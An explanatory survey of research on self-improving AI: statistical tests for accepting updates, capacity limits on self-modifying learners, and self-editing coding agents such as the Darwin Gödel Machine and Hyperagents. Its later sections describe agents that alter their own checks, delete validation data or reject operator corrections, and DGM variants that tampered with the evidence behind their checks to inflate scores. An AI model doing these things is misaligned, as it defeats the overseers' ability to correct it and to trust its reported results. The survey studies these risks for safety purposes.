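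The team also trained an image classifier on 100 ImageNet classes. In the first attempt, the candidate alone was correct on 3,941 of 25,000 sampled comparisons and the current model alone on 954, so the method installed the candidate. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.36% to 77.35%. The next candidate had looked slightly better during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the method rejected it. The procedure worked on a real training run, but two attempts are too few to test a guarantee about long sequences. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier learning runs as exploratory, because the recorded evidence doesn't establish that the changes made in them passed valid tests.

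A finite error budget can also stop improvement. If the evidence from any one attempt can favour a good candidate over a useless one by at most a factor $B$, the system accepts the good one with probability at most $B\alpha_k$. The expected number of acceptances over all attempts is then at most $B$ times the budget. To keep improving indefinitely, the system needs attempts that can produce ever stronger evidence, or a valid way to share evidence between attempts.

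### Controlling the share of bad updates

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (a different Gao from the one behind online scaling), allow some mistakes and limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad. Their method, TRUST, sets the error level in round $t$ to

$$\alpha_t = \min\{\alpha_{max},\; \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1} + 1)\},$$

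where $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $\rho_t$ is the fraction to spend and $R_{t-1}$ is the number of updates accepted so far. One mistake among many accepted updates is a smaller share than one among few, so each acceptance makes later tests less strict. A language model adjusts $\rho_t$ according to how promising a candidate looks. The guarantee doesn't depend on its judgement, because the total spending stays within the budget.

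Gao and colleagues let agents edit their own prompts, memory and workflows while the underlying language models stayed fixed. They tested two models on each of three benchmarks, using 200 validation examples per benchmark and 30 rounds. A greedy rule accepted any change that raised the validation score. On average, 45.59% of the changes it accepted were not improvements, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Across all runs, one version of Wu and colleagues' method accepted no updates and the other accepted three.

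The small validation sets help explain this. With 200 comparisons and the error levels above, Wu and colleagues' simplest fixed-sample test requires an observed gain of more than 19 percentage points at the first attempt and almost 28 at the tenth, and few prompt edits achieve gains that large.

The greedy rule's mistakes reduced its final gain less than their number would suggest. Averaged over the six combinations, it gained 23.6 points, against 24.8 for TRUST, and it finished ahead of TRUST in two of them. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability. At some stage of a run, the greedy rule's performance fell from its highest level by an average of 5 points, while TRUST's fell by less than 0.1.

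TRUST's formal guarantee is looser than these results. In the main experiments, it allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more, and it did not limit smaller losses. Three updates that each lost 9 points would satisfy it. In 2021, Feng and colleagues had studied this kind of gradual decline in successive versions of medical software, under the name bio-creep.

The guarantee also assumes a limit on how much reusing validation examples inflates a candidate's score. Gao and colleagues set the correction for this inflation by hand and give no way to estimate the right value from data. On one benchmark, 23.33% of updates were non-improving with no correction, 10% at the default setting and 0% at a stronger one. Capping the capacity of candidates limits the same kind of overfitting by restricting what the system may become.

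## Capacity limits on self-modification

A capacity limit restricts which functions a learner can reach, however it modifies itself. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang et al., October 2025, since revised and retitled) bases a theory of self-modification on such limits. The agent it describes makes a change when it can prove that the change would immediately raise its utility score, a short-sighted version of the Gödel machine's rule. The theory concerns when such an agent can still learn from a limited number of examples.

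### PAC learning and VC dimension

Let $R(h)$ be the true error rate of a classifier $h$, meaning its chance of mislabelling a new example. A class of functions $H$ is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner can come close to the best function in $H$ using a limited amount of data. More exactly, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ there must be a sample size $m$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's output $\hat h$ satisfies

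$$R(\hat h) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in H} R(h) + \varepsilon.$$

The same $m$ has to work for every distribution of examples, which makes the guarantee distribution-free. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution.

With two possible labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Polynomial classifiers of degree 1, for example, can give the points −½ and ½ any of the four pairs of labels. They cannot label three points +, −, + in order, because a straight line crosses zero at most once, so their VC dimension is 2. Polynomials of degree $d$ have VC dimension $d+1$, since they can take any values at $d+1$ points but cannot change sign more than $d$ times.

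A class of dimension 100 can fit some sets of 100 training points perfectly even if coin flips decided the labels, so a perfect fit to those points is no evidence of learning. Measured error becomes informative when there are many more examples than dimensions. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the error measured on $n$ examples and $K$ the dimension. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R(h) - \hat R(h)| \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

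for every function in the class at once. Wang and colleagues leave the constant $c$ unspecified. Because the bound covers every function, it still holds when the learner looks at the data before choosing one.

### One limit for all reachable functions

Wang and colleagues divide a learner's state into five parts, each of which the learner might change:

| Part | Example of a change | Effect on the functions it can reach |
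|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | new optimiser | none, if the class stays the same |
| Expressible functions | higher polynomial degree | adds functions |
| Architecture | extra layer | depends on what the new structure can express |
| Computing substrate | less memory | may put some functions out of reach |
| Acceptance rule | stricter test | determines which other changes happen |

They then take the union of all the function classes the agent could reach through any sequence of changes its acceptance rule allows. Their main theorem is that distribution-free learning remains possible exactly when this union has finite VC dimension.

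If the dimension is finite, the bound above applies whichever class the agent ends up using. If it is infinite, then for any sample size $m$ the union can label some set of $2m$ points in every possible way. Suppose the examples are drawn uniformly from these points, and each point's label was fixed beforehand by a fair coin flip. After $m$ examples, the learner has seen at most half the points and can only guess the labels of the rest. Its average error is therefore at least a quarter, even though some function in the union fits every point. This holds for every $m$, so no sample size is large enough to guarantee a low error.

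Bounding the VC dimension of each class doesn't bound the VC dimension of their union. A class containing one function has dimension 0, because it can't give any point both labels. Suppose that for every finite set of whole numbers, there is a class containing only the function that labels those numbers + and all others −. Each class has dimension 0, but their union can label any finite set of whole numbers in every possible way, so it has infinite dimension.

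An agent that moves among these classes can memorise its data. Suppose every number up to a million has the label + and the agent has seen 100 of them. It can switch to the class whose only function labels just those 100 numbers +. This class still has dimension 0 and the training error is zero, but the function mislabels 99.99% of the numbers.

Capping each class's capacity separately is sufficient when each class contains the one before it, as with polynomials of rising degree. A short list of fixed functions is also fairly safe, because labelling $n$ points in every possible way takes $2^n$ functions. A list of 1,000 can therefore do this for at most nine points.

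The early version of the theorem used the largest dimension of any single class. Its proof worked only because Wang and colleagues also assumed that all the classes lay inside one family of limited dimension. For architectures, they treated a limit on each network as a limit on all the networks together, a mistake that the single-function example illustrates. The current version uses the dimension of the union of the classes, and they point out that bounding each class separately is not enough.

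Even a finite dimension doesn't guarantee learning if the computer has too little memory. The classifiers that label a whole number + when it is at least some threshold form a class of dimension 1. A learner whose memory has only $N$ possible states can finish training with at most $N$ different classifiers. Together, these classifiers can label any one number in at most $2^N$ ways. Since there are infinitely many numbers, there are two that every classifier the learner can produce labels the same. If the true threshold lies between those two numbers and each makes up half the data, the learner is wrong half the time. Wang and colleagues use a similar argument to show that moving to a weaker machine can make learning impossible. Learning remains possible after a move between machines that can simulate each other.

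### The two gates

Wang and colleagues propose two tests for every change to keep an agent within the theorem's limits. Let $\hat R_V$ be the error on a validation set, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the error bound above, computed for that set.

- **Validation gate:** the change must lower $\hat R_V$ by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen margin.
- **Capacity gate:** the new class must lie inside a family, fixed beforehand, whose VC dimension is at most $K$.

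The new classifier's true error is at most $\varepsilon$ above its measured error, and the old classifier's true error is at most $\varepsilon$ below its measured error. If the measured error falls by $2\varepsilon + \tau$ when the new classifier replaces the old one, the true error therefore falls by at least $\tau$. Since the bound holds for every classifier in the capped family at once, the agent can test any number of proposals on the same validation set.

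If $h_0$ is the initial classifier and $R^*$ is the lowest true error in the capped family, the agent can accept at most

$$\frac{R(h_0) - R^*}{\tau}$$

changes. With a margin of 0.02, an agent that starts at 30% error in a family whose best member has 10% error can accept at most ten.

The required gain depends heavily on the amount of validation data. The values in the table are for $K = 50$, 95% confidence, $\tau = 0.02$ and $c = 1$.

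| Validation examples | $\varepsilon$ | Required gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.073 | 0.166 |
| 100,000 | 0.023 | 0.066 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.035 |

With 10,000 examples, an agent whose measured error is 15% can never change again, because even a perfect classifier would improve on it by less than the required 0.166. With a million examples, the agent described earlier could accept about six changes before reaching 10% error, so the limit of ten is generous.

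Testing each proposal on fresh data, as Wu and colleagues do in their statistical version of the Gödel machine, requires no capacity limit. For a single comparison on 10,000 fresh examples, a standard bound gives a required gain of about 0.045 with the same margin and confidence. But each attempt uses up its examples, so a million examples would cover 100 attempts, and sharing the 5% error equally among them raises the required gain to 0.059. The two gates need only 0.035 and allow unlimited attempts, so reusing the data is worthwhile here if $c$ is close to 1. At $c = 3$, the gates would require a gain of 0.064, and reuse would lose its advantage over fresh data.

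The gates also don't ensure that the agent finds a good classifier. In the early version, Wang and colleagues claimed that the final classifier would be almost as good as the best one in the whole capped family. This doesn't hold in general, because the validation gate may reject every change and leave the agent in a poor initial class. Their current guarantee compares the final classifier only with others in the agent's final class.

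### Changing only the learning rule

When the agent changes only its learning rule, its hypothesis class keeps the same VC dimension. If that dimension is finite, any rule that minimises training error still learns, and if it is infinite, no rule can provide a distribution-free guarantee. Practical training often stops before reaching a minimum, so Wang and colleagues separately bound the generalisation gap for gradient descent on randomly chosen training examples. This gap is the amount by which true error exceeds training error.

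Let $M$ be the sum of all the step sizes in a run and $m$ the number of training examples. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the weights, and the gradients must be bounded. The expected gap is then at most

$$\frac{C}{m}\, M e^{\beta M},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the loss. The proof compares two runs that make the same random choices on datasets differing in one example:

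1. With probability $1/m$, a step picks the example that differs. This can push the two sets of weights apart by an amount proportional to the step size $\eta$.
2. Otherwise both runs use the same example. Their weights already differ, so their gradients may differ too, which can stretch the distance between them by a factor of up to $1 + \beta\eta$.
3. Over the whole run, these factors multiply to at most $e^{\beta M}$.

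If replacing one example barely changes the trained weights, the learner can't have relied much on memorising it.

The early version had no exponential factor. Its proof divided the stretching by $m$, as if it happened only when a step picked the changed example, whereas it can happen at nearly every other step. The correction matters a great deal. For $\beta = C = 1$ and 500 examples, the current bound is about 0.03 when the step sizes sum to 2, but about 4.8 when they sum to 6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the larger figure guarantees nothing. (For convex losses and small enough steps, the stretching doesn't occur, as Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016.)

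The schedule of step sizes also must not depend on the training sample. The proof uses the same schedule for both runs, but a controller that reacts to training data could produce different step sizes when a single example changes. This requirement excludes hypergradient descent and IDBD. A schedule fixed in advance, or tuned on unrelated datasets, qualifies. The bound therefore covers few of the controllers that adapt their learning rule during a run.

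A small gap doesn't imply a small error either. An agent that sets every step size to zero has no expected gap, because it learns nothing.

### The experiments that disappeared

The early version included two numerical experiments, and the current version has none. In one experiment, a logistic classifier could raise its polynomial degree step by step up to 30. It had 150 training and 60 validation examples, with 35% of the labels flipped. A policy that accepted any increase in degree that didn't raise training loss ended with a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the policy with two gates.

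This was weak evidence for the theory. The experiment set the unspecified constant to 0.10. With 60 validation examples and the stated cap of 31, a constant of 1 would have required the error rate to fall by more than 1.5, which is impossible. The cap may also have had no effect. A polynomial of degree 30 in one input has dimension 31, so if the program measured capacity by dimension, the validation gate alone produced the difference.

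The other experiment kept the class fixed and stopped training once the step sizes summed to 2.5. Training longer widened the gap between test and training loss, as expected from overfitting. The theorems don't depend on these experiments, but losing the experiments removes the main evidence that the limits matter in practice.

### Large networks and infinite unions

The most obvious objection is that very large neural networks work. VC dimension is hard to compute for a network, so Wang and colleagues suggest capping an upper bound on it instead, such as a constant times $W \log W$ for a ReLU network with $W$ weights. If the constant is 1, a network with a million weights has a bound of about 14 million, and bringing the error term down to 0.05 would take about 5.5 billion examples. Engineers routinely train networks of that size successfully on far fewer.

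Wang and colleagues acknowledged this in the early version, but argued that an agent which enlarges itself hundreds of times accumulates risk that the helpful tendencies of ordinary training can't offset. Their only support was the polynomial experiment, which allowed at most 30 increases. They also claimed that an agent without capacity limits has no basis for a learning guarantee. This is too strong, because tests on fresh data can limit the risk of a harmful change at any capacity. The theorem gives the conditions for a worst-case guarantee, but an agent that doesn't meet them may still learn well on the data it encounters.

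Some infinite unions are learnable in a weaker sense. Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s, chooses the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. The union of the polynomials of all degrees has infinite dimension, so no single sample size works for every target. With $c = 1$ and 95% confidence, an error term of 0.05 takes about 3,600 examples if the best polynomial has degree 5 and about 200,000 if it has degree 500. A learner using this method eventually gets close to the best polynomial, but the number of examples this takes is not known beforehand.

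In the early version, Wang and colleagues suggested, as practical advice, letting the cap grow in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. With $K = \sqrt{m}$, the error term still falls from about 0.10 at 10,000 examples to 0.01 at 100 million. However, the cap then grows without limit as data accumulate, so the agent gives up the uniform guarantee in exchange for room to improve. For a system that runs for years, this seems better than a fixed cap.

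### What makes an agent destroy its ability to learn

Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will enlarge themselves until they can no longer learn reliably. In the proofs, the agent's utility never falls when the fit to the data improves, and it includes a bonus that always rises with VC dimension. One of the results also requires that the agent can always find a change that adds at least one dimension and still fits the data. Every such change raises the utility, so the agent never stops growing.

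Few designers would reward capacity for its own sake. Without such a reward, a polynomial classifier that modifies itself to improve its fit to $m$ training points gains nothing by going beyond degree $m-1$, where it can fit them all. It stops growing there, though it can already overfit badly by then. The reward for capacity is therefore needed only to explain unbounded growth.

The main results also assume one kind of change at a time, unless the designer specifies the union for all kinds together. Combined changes can add far more capacity than each would alone. A polynomial classifier with 10 inputs and degree 2 has 66 terms and a VC dimension of 66. Raising the degree to 3 gives 286, doubling the inputs gives 231, and doing both gives 1,771. If separate checks compared each change with a cap of 300, both changes would pass and the agent would have nearly six times the permitted capacity.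 The capacity gate therefore has to check the whole learner with all the proposed changes applied.

### Protecting the gates

The gates don't help if the agent can alter them. If the cap $K$ is 50 and the agent can write to the memory that holds it, the agent could set $K$ to 1,000, and almost any candidate would then pass the capacity gate. An agent that can delete validation examples could remove the ones its candidate gets wrong.

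Some edits to the gates don't threaten the guarantee. Raising $\tau$, for instance, only makes the validation gate stricter, so a fixed comparison could approve it without the agent having to trust its own proofs. But an agent that could freely tighten its gates might set $\tau$ to 1 and reject nearly all later changes, including corrections from its operators.

This loss of correctability is the subject of a position paper by Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call an agent teachable if, after any permitted sequence of changes to itself, it can still absorb new human information, such as corrections and revised constraints. An agent can lose this ability in several ways:

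- It discards distinctions that seem useless for its task but that it would need in order to understand a correction.
- Its learning rule gives corrections less and less weight, while task rewards keep their influence.
- Its acceptance rule comes to reject changes that would make it easier to correct.

The agent may behave acceptably throughout, and it need not aim to resist its operators. A capacity cap wouldn't prevent this, since an agent that ignores every correction can have a very small function class. The position paper therefore adds a learnability floor. Before accepting a change, the system would check that a limited set of corrections could still alter the agent's behaviour in a general way, by more than some threshold. The paper also proposes reserving some adaptation capacity that ordinary optimisation can't use up.

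To protect the gates themselves, Wang and colleagues suggest monitors that the agent can't modify, outside approval, hardware limits, or applying the same limits to edits of the gates as to other edits. They acknowledge that each option has limitations but do not compare them. Several working coding agents already keep their evaluation out of the agent's reach.

Wang and colleagues fairly call their experiment a toy illustration, and it offers little support for the wider argument. Two learners trained on the same artificial classification task, one until its step sizes summed to 2.40 and the other until they summed to 5.76. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the generalisation gap was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. After an identical round of correction, accuracy on held-out corrections rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first learner and 0.44 for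 the second. The reported spreads, 0.39 and 0.33 points, were several times the difference between these gains. Neither learner modified itself, and the second simply trained for longer.

*Position* says in its abstract on the conference website that existing safety work optimises the "wrong primary target". The paper itself describes that work as necessary but incomplete, and its arguments support only this milder claim.

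### A check the agent cannot rewrite

Lu's *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* contains a small model in which protecting one check is enough for an exact guarantee. An agent learns an unknown yes-or-no rule by questioning a teacher who always answers correctly. The agent may rewrite the program that proposes its questions, but not the record of answers or the check that decides when it has asked enough.

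Each input $x$ has a known list of $d$ binary features, $\phi(x)$, and the unknown rule is a binary vector $\theta$. The correct answer is

$$f_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot \phi(x) \pmod 2,$$

which is 1 if an odd number of the features selected by $\theta$ are present. If one input's features are the sum, modulo 2, of those of earlier inputs, its answer is the sum of theirs. Asking about it would add no information.

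In Lu's example, the features of a whole number are its last three binary digits, starting with the lowest. The unknown rule is $\theta = (1,1,0)$, and the agent's proposer wants to ask about 3, 5 and 6:

| Input | Features | Answer under (1,1,0) | Answer under (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1,1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | (0,1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | 1 | 0 |

The answers for 3, 5 and 6 fit both rules. The features of 6 are the sum of those of 3 and 5, so the three questions supply only two independent pieces of information (their rank is two). An agent that stopped there could pass every test and still be wrong about 1.

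The protected procedure avoids this as follows:

1. Compare the rank of the questions asked so far with the full rank, which a designer has supplied along with a set of inputs that reaches it. Stop if they are equal.
2. Run the proposer for a limited time, and accept its question only if it would raise the rank.
3. If the proposer fails, choose a suitable input from the designer's set.
4. Ask the teacher, record the answer and let the proposer rewrite itself.

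Here the check rejects 6, so the agent asks about 1 instead. The third answer determines the rule, so the agent can then answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher. In general, the procedure needs at most $r$ questions, where $r$ is the full rank. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer, because there are $2^r$ possible rules and each answer can at best halve their number. A bad proposer can waste computing time, but it can't make the agent stop too early or ask the teacher a useless question.

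Lu's simulations show why the agent's stopping rule matters. In one setting, 90% of inputs came from a common part of the feature space and the rest from the whole space. Stopping once predictions looked stable left the error above the 2% target in 193 of 600 trials. When only 1% of inputs came from the whole space, waiting for random inputs to reach full rank succeeded within the question limit in 4.83% of trials, while choosing from the designer's set always succeeded. With a statistical test on fresh answers, the agent stopped in 90.67% of trials, with no observed violation of the target. The test certified low average error, which may be enough in practice, but not a correct answer to every input.

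Self-revision improved the proposer, but a fixed greedy rule did slightly better with far fewer sample inputs. In a test with 12 features, Lu changed which inputs were common partway through and measured the share of inputs whose answers the agent could already deduce, averaged over the questions before completion. This share was 9.4% with a frozen proposer, 49.7% with a self-revised one and 53.2% with the greedy rule. The greedy rule used 768 sample inputs per episode, while the self-revised proposer used 49,920. All three methods finished after 12 questions, so self-revision improved only the order of the questions.

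### What no general method can certify

The check depends on knowing the full rank. For binary digits the full rank is easy to prove, but Lu shows that no method can find it for arbitrary feature programs, even with one feature. For any program $e$, let the feature $\phi_e(n)$ be 1 if $e$ stops within $n$ steps and 0 otherwise. A computer can always evaluate this feature by running $e$ for $n$ steps. The full rank is 1 if $e$ ever stops and 0 if it runs forever, so a method that always found the rank would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

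Lu proves a similar result for choosing tests. Given two programs that always return an answer, no general method can produce a finite list of inputs guaranteed to reveal any difference between them. The proof compares $\phi_e$ with a program that always returns 0. If the two programs are guaranteed to differ, a search will eventually find an input that separates them, but otherwise it may never end.

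The class containing both functions from the same pair of programs has VC dimension 1 if $e$ stops, because the functions then label some input differently, and 0 if $e$ never stops, because they are then the same function. No general method can therefore compute the VC dimension of a class from its code. A capacity gate that handles arbitrary rewrites needs an upper bound proved for a restricted kind of program, such as the formula based on a network's number of weights, and it must reject any program to which no such bound applies.

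## Coding agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

A coding agent that edits its own program can make rewrites that no capacity bound covers, so designers of such agents rely on test scores instead. A coding agent consists of a language model and the program around it, which Ren and colleagues call the scaffold. The program decides what text the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. In the systems below, the model's weights stay frozen and the agent edits the program. No inner learner adjusts the agent's parameters, so the main division is between fixed weights and editable code. (Language models that retrain themselves, such as SEAL, change the weights instead.)

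### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with benchmark results. Their system, DGM, starts with one simple coding agent that can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration works as follows:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
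2. The parent's language model reads the parent's code and the logs of a benchmark task, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

This acceptance rule is very loose. An agent's score mainly affects how often it becomes a parent, whereas the success-story algorithm discards a policy that fails its check. Keeping weaker agents was useful. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, had scored below their own parents.

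Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that people had confirmed were solvable. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short pieces of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best.

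Two comparison systems did worse on both benchmarks. In one, the initial agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. The other had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder.

The best agent's score on the tasks used to choose it is probably inflated. It solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The initial agent scored about 14% on both, so the full benchmark wasn't noticeably harder for it. More likely, the best agent's score on the 50 tasks was partly luck, because it was picked from 80 agents for doing well on them.

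Tests with other models and benchmarks are more convincing. The agent that DGM developed on SWE-bench using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks when run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. It also solved 28.9% of tasks on Polyglot, which DGM had not used to develop it, almost as many as the agent developed on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent.

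In a side experiment on reducing hallucination, some DGM variants tampered with the signals that the check relied on, which raised their scores without solving the problem. Keeping the check fixed is therefore not enough if the agent can edit the code that supplies the check's evidence. The main experiments ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded every change. These precautions limit damage and help people trace problems, but they don't make the score a better measure.

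### A high score can have weak descendants

DGM assumes that an agent that solves more programming tasks is also better at improving its own code. This is plausible because both involve programming, but an agent can be good at one and not the other. For example, an agent might do well on a benchmark because it has a complicated set of special-purpose tools that later agents struggle to modify.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (a different Wang from the one behind the two gates) report such a mismatch in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025). They found that an agent's own benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Their alternative measure, clade metaproductivity, combines the results of an agent's descendants. In biology, a clade is an ancestor and everything descended from it.

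A made-up example shows how the rankings can differ. Each agent below has attempted 60 tasks:

| Family | Parent solves | Its three children solve | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12, 15 and 18 | 75 of 240 (31%) |
| B | 24 | 27, 30 and 33 | 114 of 240 (48%) |

Choosing by the parents' own scores favours A, but B's descendants do much better. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA, another self-editing coding agent, selects strictly by the agents' own scores, so the agent with the best benchmark results makes the next change.

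The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by Thompson sampling. It represents uncertainty about each family's true success rate as a probability distribution, draws one value from each distribution and picks the family with the highest value. Suppose family A has solved 3 of its first 10 tasks and family B 5 of 10. If all success rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the method would still choose A about one time in five. With the 240 results per family in the table, it would almost never choose A. Early bad luck therefore doesn't rule out a family, and the search concentrates on the better one as evidence accumulates.

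Like the success-story algorithm, this method can credit a poor change with gains that came from a later one. A new agent also has no descendants, so at first the method has to use the agent's own score instead of theirs.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how coding agents develop, knowing the true clade metaproductivity would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. Their system can only estimate this quantity from the descendants it has created, so the theorem doesn't show that its choices are optimal. They report that the system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less computing time. These results are better evidence than the theorem that the estimates are useful.

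### Making the modifying agent editable

DGM keeps one important part of the improvement procedure fixed, the prompt that turns test results into a proposal for the next change. People wrote this prompt for coding. Outside coding, an agent may get better at its task without getting better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al., March 2026, revised November 2026) gives the example of poetry, where writing better poems would not necessarily help an agent edit its own code.

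A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and a modifying agent, which the paper calls the meta agent, creates new versions of the program. The modifying agent can edit both parts, including the code that determines how it makes later edits. Zhang and colleagues combined this design with DGM's archive and called the result DGM-H.

The starting program is very simple. Its task agent sends the input to a language model once and returns the reply. Its modifying agent receives the location of the code and past results, the number of iterations left, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It has the same two kinds of tool as the initial DGM agent.

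The main experiments used two tasks in the same run:

- **Paper review:** predict from the text of an AI paper whether a conference accepted it. The search used separate training and validation papers, and the final test used 100 others.
- **Robot reward design:** write a reward function for a simulated four-legged robot. A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, then trains the robot with it. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its torso as high as possible.

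The second task does have an inner learner, PPO, which adjusts the robot's policy, but the hyperagent changes only PPO's reward function. Parent selection used the average performance on the two tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times, for 100 iterations each time. The table gives median test scores, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets. With only five runs, each interval extends from the worst run to the best.

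| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H, modifying agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

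Every DGM-H run beat every run with the modifying agent fixed, on both tasks. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen on a given task about once in 252 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The paper reports p < 0.05 from a signed-rank test. If that test used five pairs of runs, it must have been one-sided, because the smallest possible two-sided value is 0.0625.)

The margin on the robot task was small, though. A reward function that rewards only torso height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. To do better, the robot has to crouch and jump, so its reward function must encourage movements that first lower the torso. DGM-H almost always found such functions, while the hand-customised DGM often got no further than functions that make the robot stand.

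### What the zeros mean

Much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review came from learning to return answers in the required format. The starting program scored zero because its answers weren't in that format, although its language model could already judge papers. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so guessing in the required format probably scores about half.

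A reviewer that other researchers had designed by hand is a more informative baseline, and it scored 0.630. DGM-H's median run matched the conference's decisions on eight more papers out of 100 than this baseline did, and its worst run matched on four fewer. The decisions are public, so the language model may remember some of them, and Zhang and colleagues say future tests should control for this. The test measures agreement with past decisions, which is a weak measure of review quality.

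The fixed modifying agent's score of 0.0 also has to be read in light of the format problem, because in most runs that agent probably never got the task agent to answer properly. The comparison shows that an editable modifying agent could get past an obstacle that usually stopped the original, but it doesn't measure how much self-modification improves a system that already works.

The hand-customised DGM is a stronger comparison because people had adapted its fixed instructions to the new tasks. DGM-H had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. DGM-H achieved similar results without that customisation, which would save work when applying the method to a new kind of task.

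People had already designed DGM's instructions for coding, and making them editable brought no clear advantage on coding tasks. With editable instructions, DGM-H improved from 8.4% to a median of 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, with 28.0% in its best run. The original DGM had made a similar gain, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

### What the modifying agents added

Several modifying agents changed the improvement procedure by adding a record of past scores and a memory for notes about why changes had worked or failed. In one run, the notes recorded that version 55 reviewed papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many good ones. Version 66 had overcorrected. It accepted 94% of papers and was only 52% accurate. The next edit gave the reviewer explicit criteria for rejection and told it to reject borderline papers by default.

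Another modifying agent added a check for predictions that nearly all had the same label. This check detected the reviewer version that accepted 99% of papers, and the corrected version reached 63% accuracy. Some modifying agents also wrote rules for making ambitious changes when many iterations remained and cautious ones when few did.

These additions are plausible causes of the improvement, but Zhang and colleagues did not remove them one at a time, and their transfer experiment tests the modifying agent as a whole. A memory might help a great deal, or the improvement might come from a better prompt introduced alongside it.

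### Transfer to mathematics grading

The new task was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs and had each produce 50 new task agents. They kept each hyperagent's modifying agent fixed so that the result would measure skill already acquired. They measured the gain in test accuracy from the starting task agent to the best new one, which they chose using validation data.

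They selected the hyperagents by their descendants' progress, using

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (s_j - s_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}.$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s score, $D(i)$ is the set of its descendants, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. A gain of 0.2 counts as 0.12 after one generation and about 0.04 after three. This favours agents whose descendants improved quickly, since later gains could be due more to changes made in between. The formula measures improvement over the ancestor, unlike a family's pooled success rate, so a high-scoring agent with stagnant descendants gets no credit.

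To find out which half of the program mattered, the team also transferred each half separately and reset the other to its original code:

| What was transferred | Gain in each run | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |
| Modifying agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |

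This result is the paper's best evidence that the improvement procedure itself had improved. The modifying agent had never worked on mathematics grading, yet it produced nearly the whole gain without the task agent that had evolved alongside it. Agents from the hand-customised DGM gained nothing in the same kind of test.

However, the task agent again started out unable to answer in the required format, and the original modifying agent could rarely fix that in 50 attempts. The experiment therefore compares a procedure that barely worked with one that worked well. The graders produced by the better procedure were still slightly less accurate than the human-designed ProofAutoGrader, which scored 0.670.

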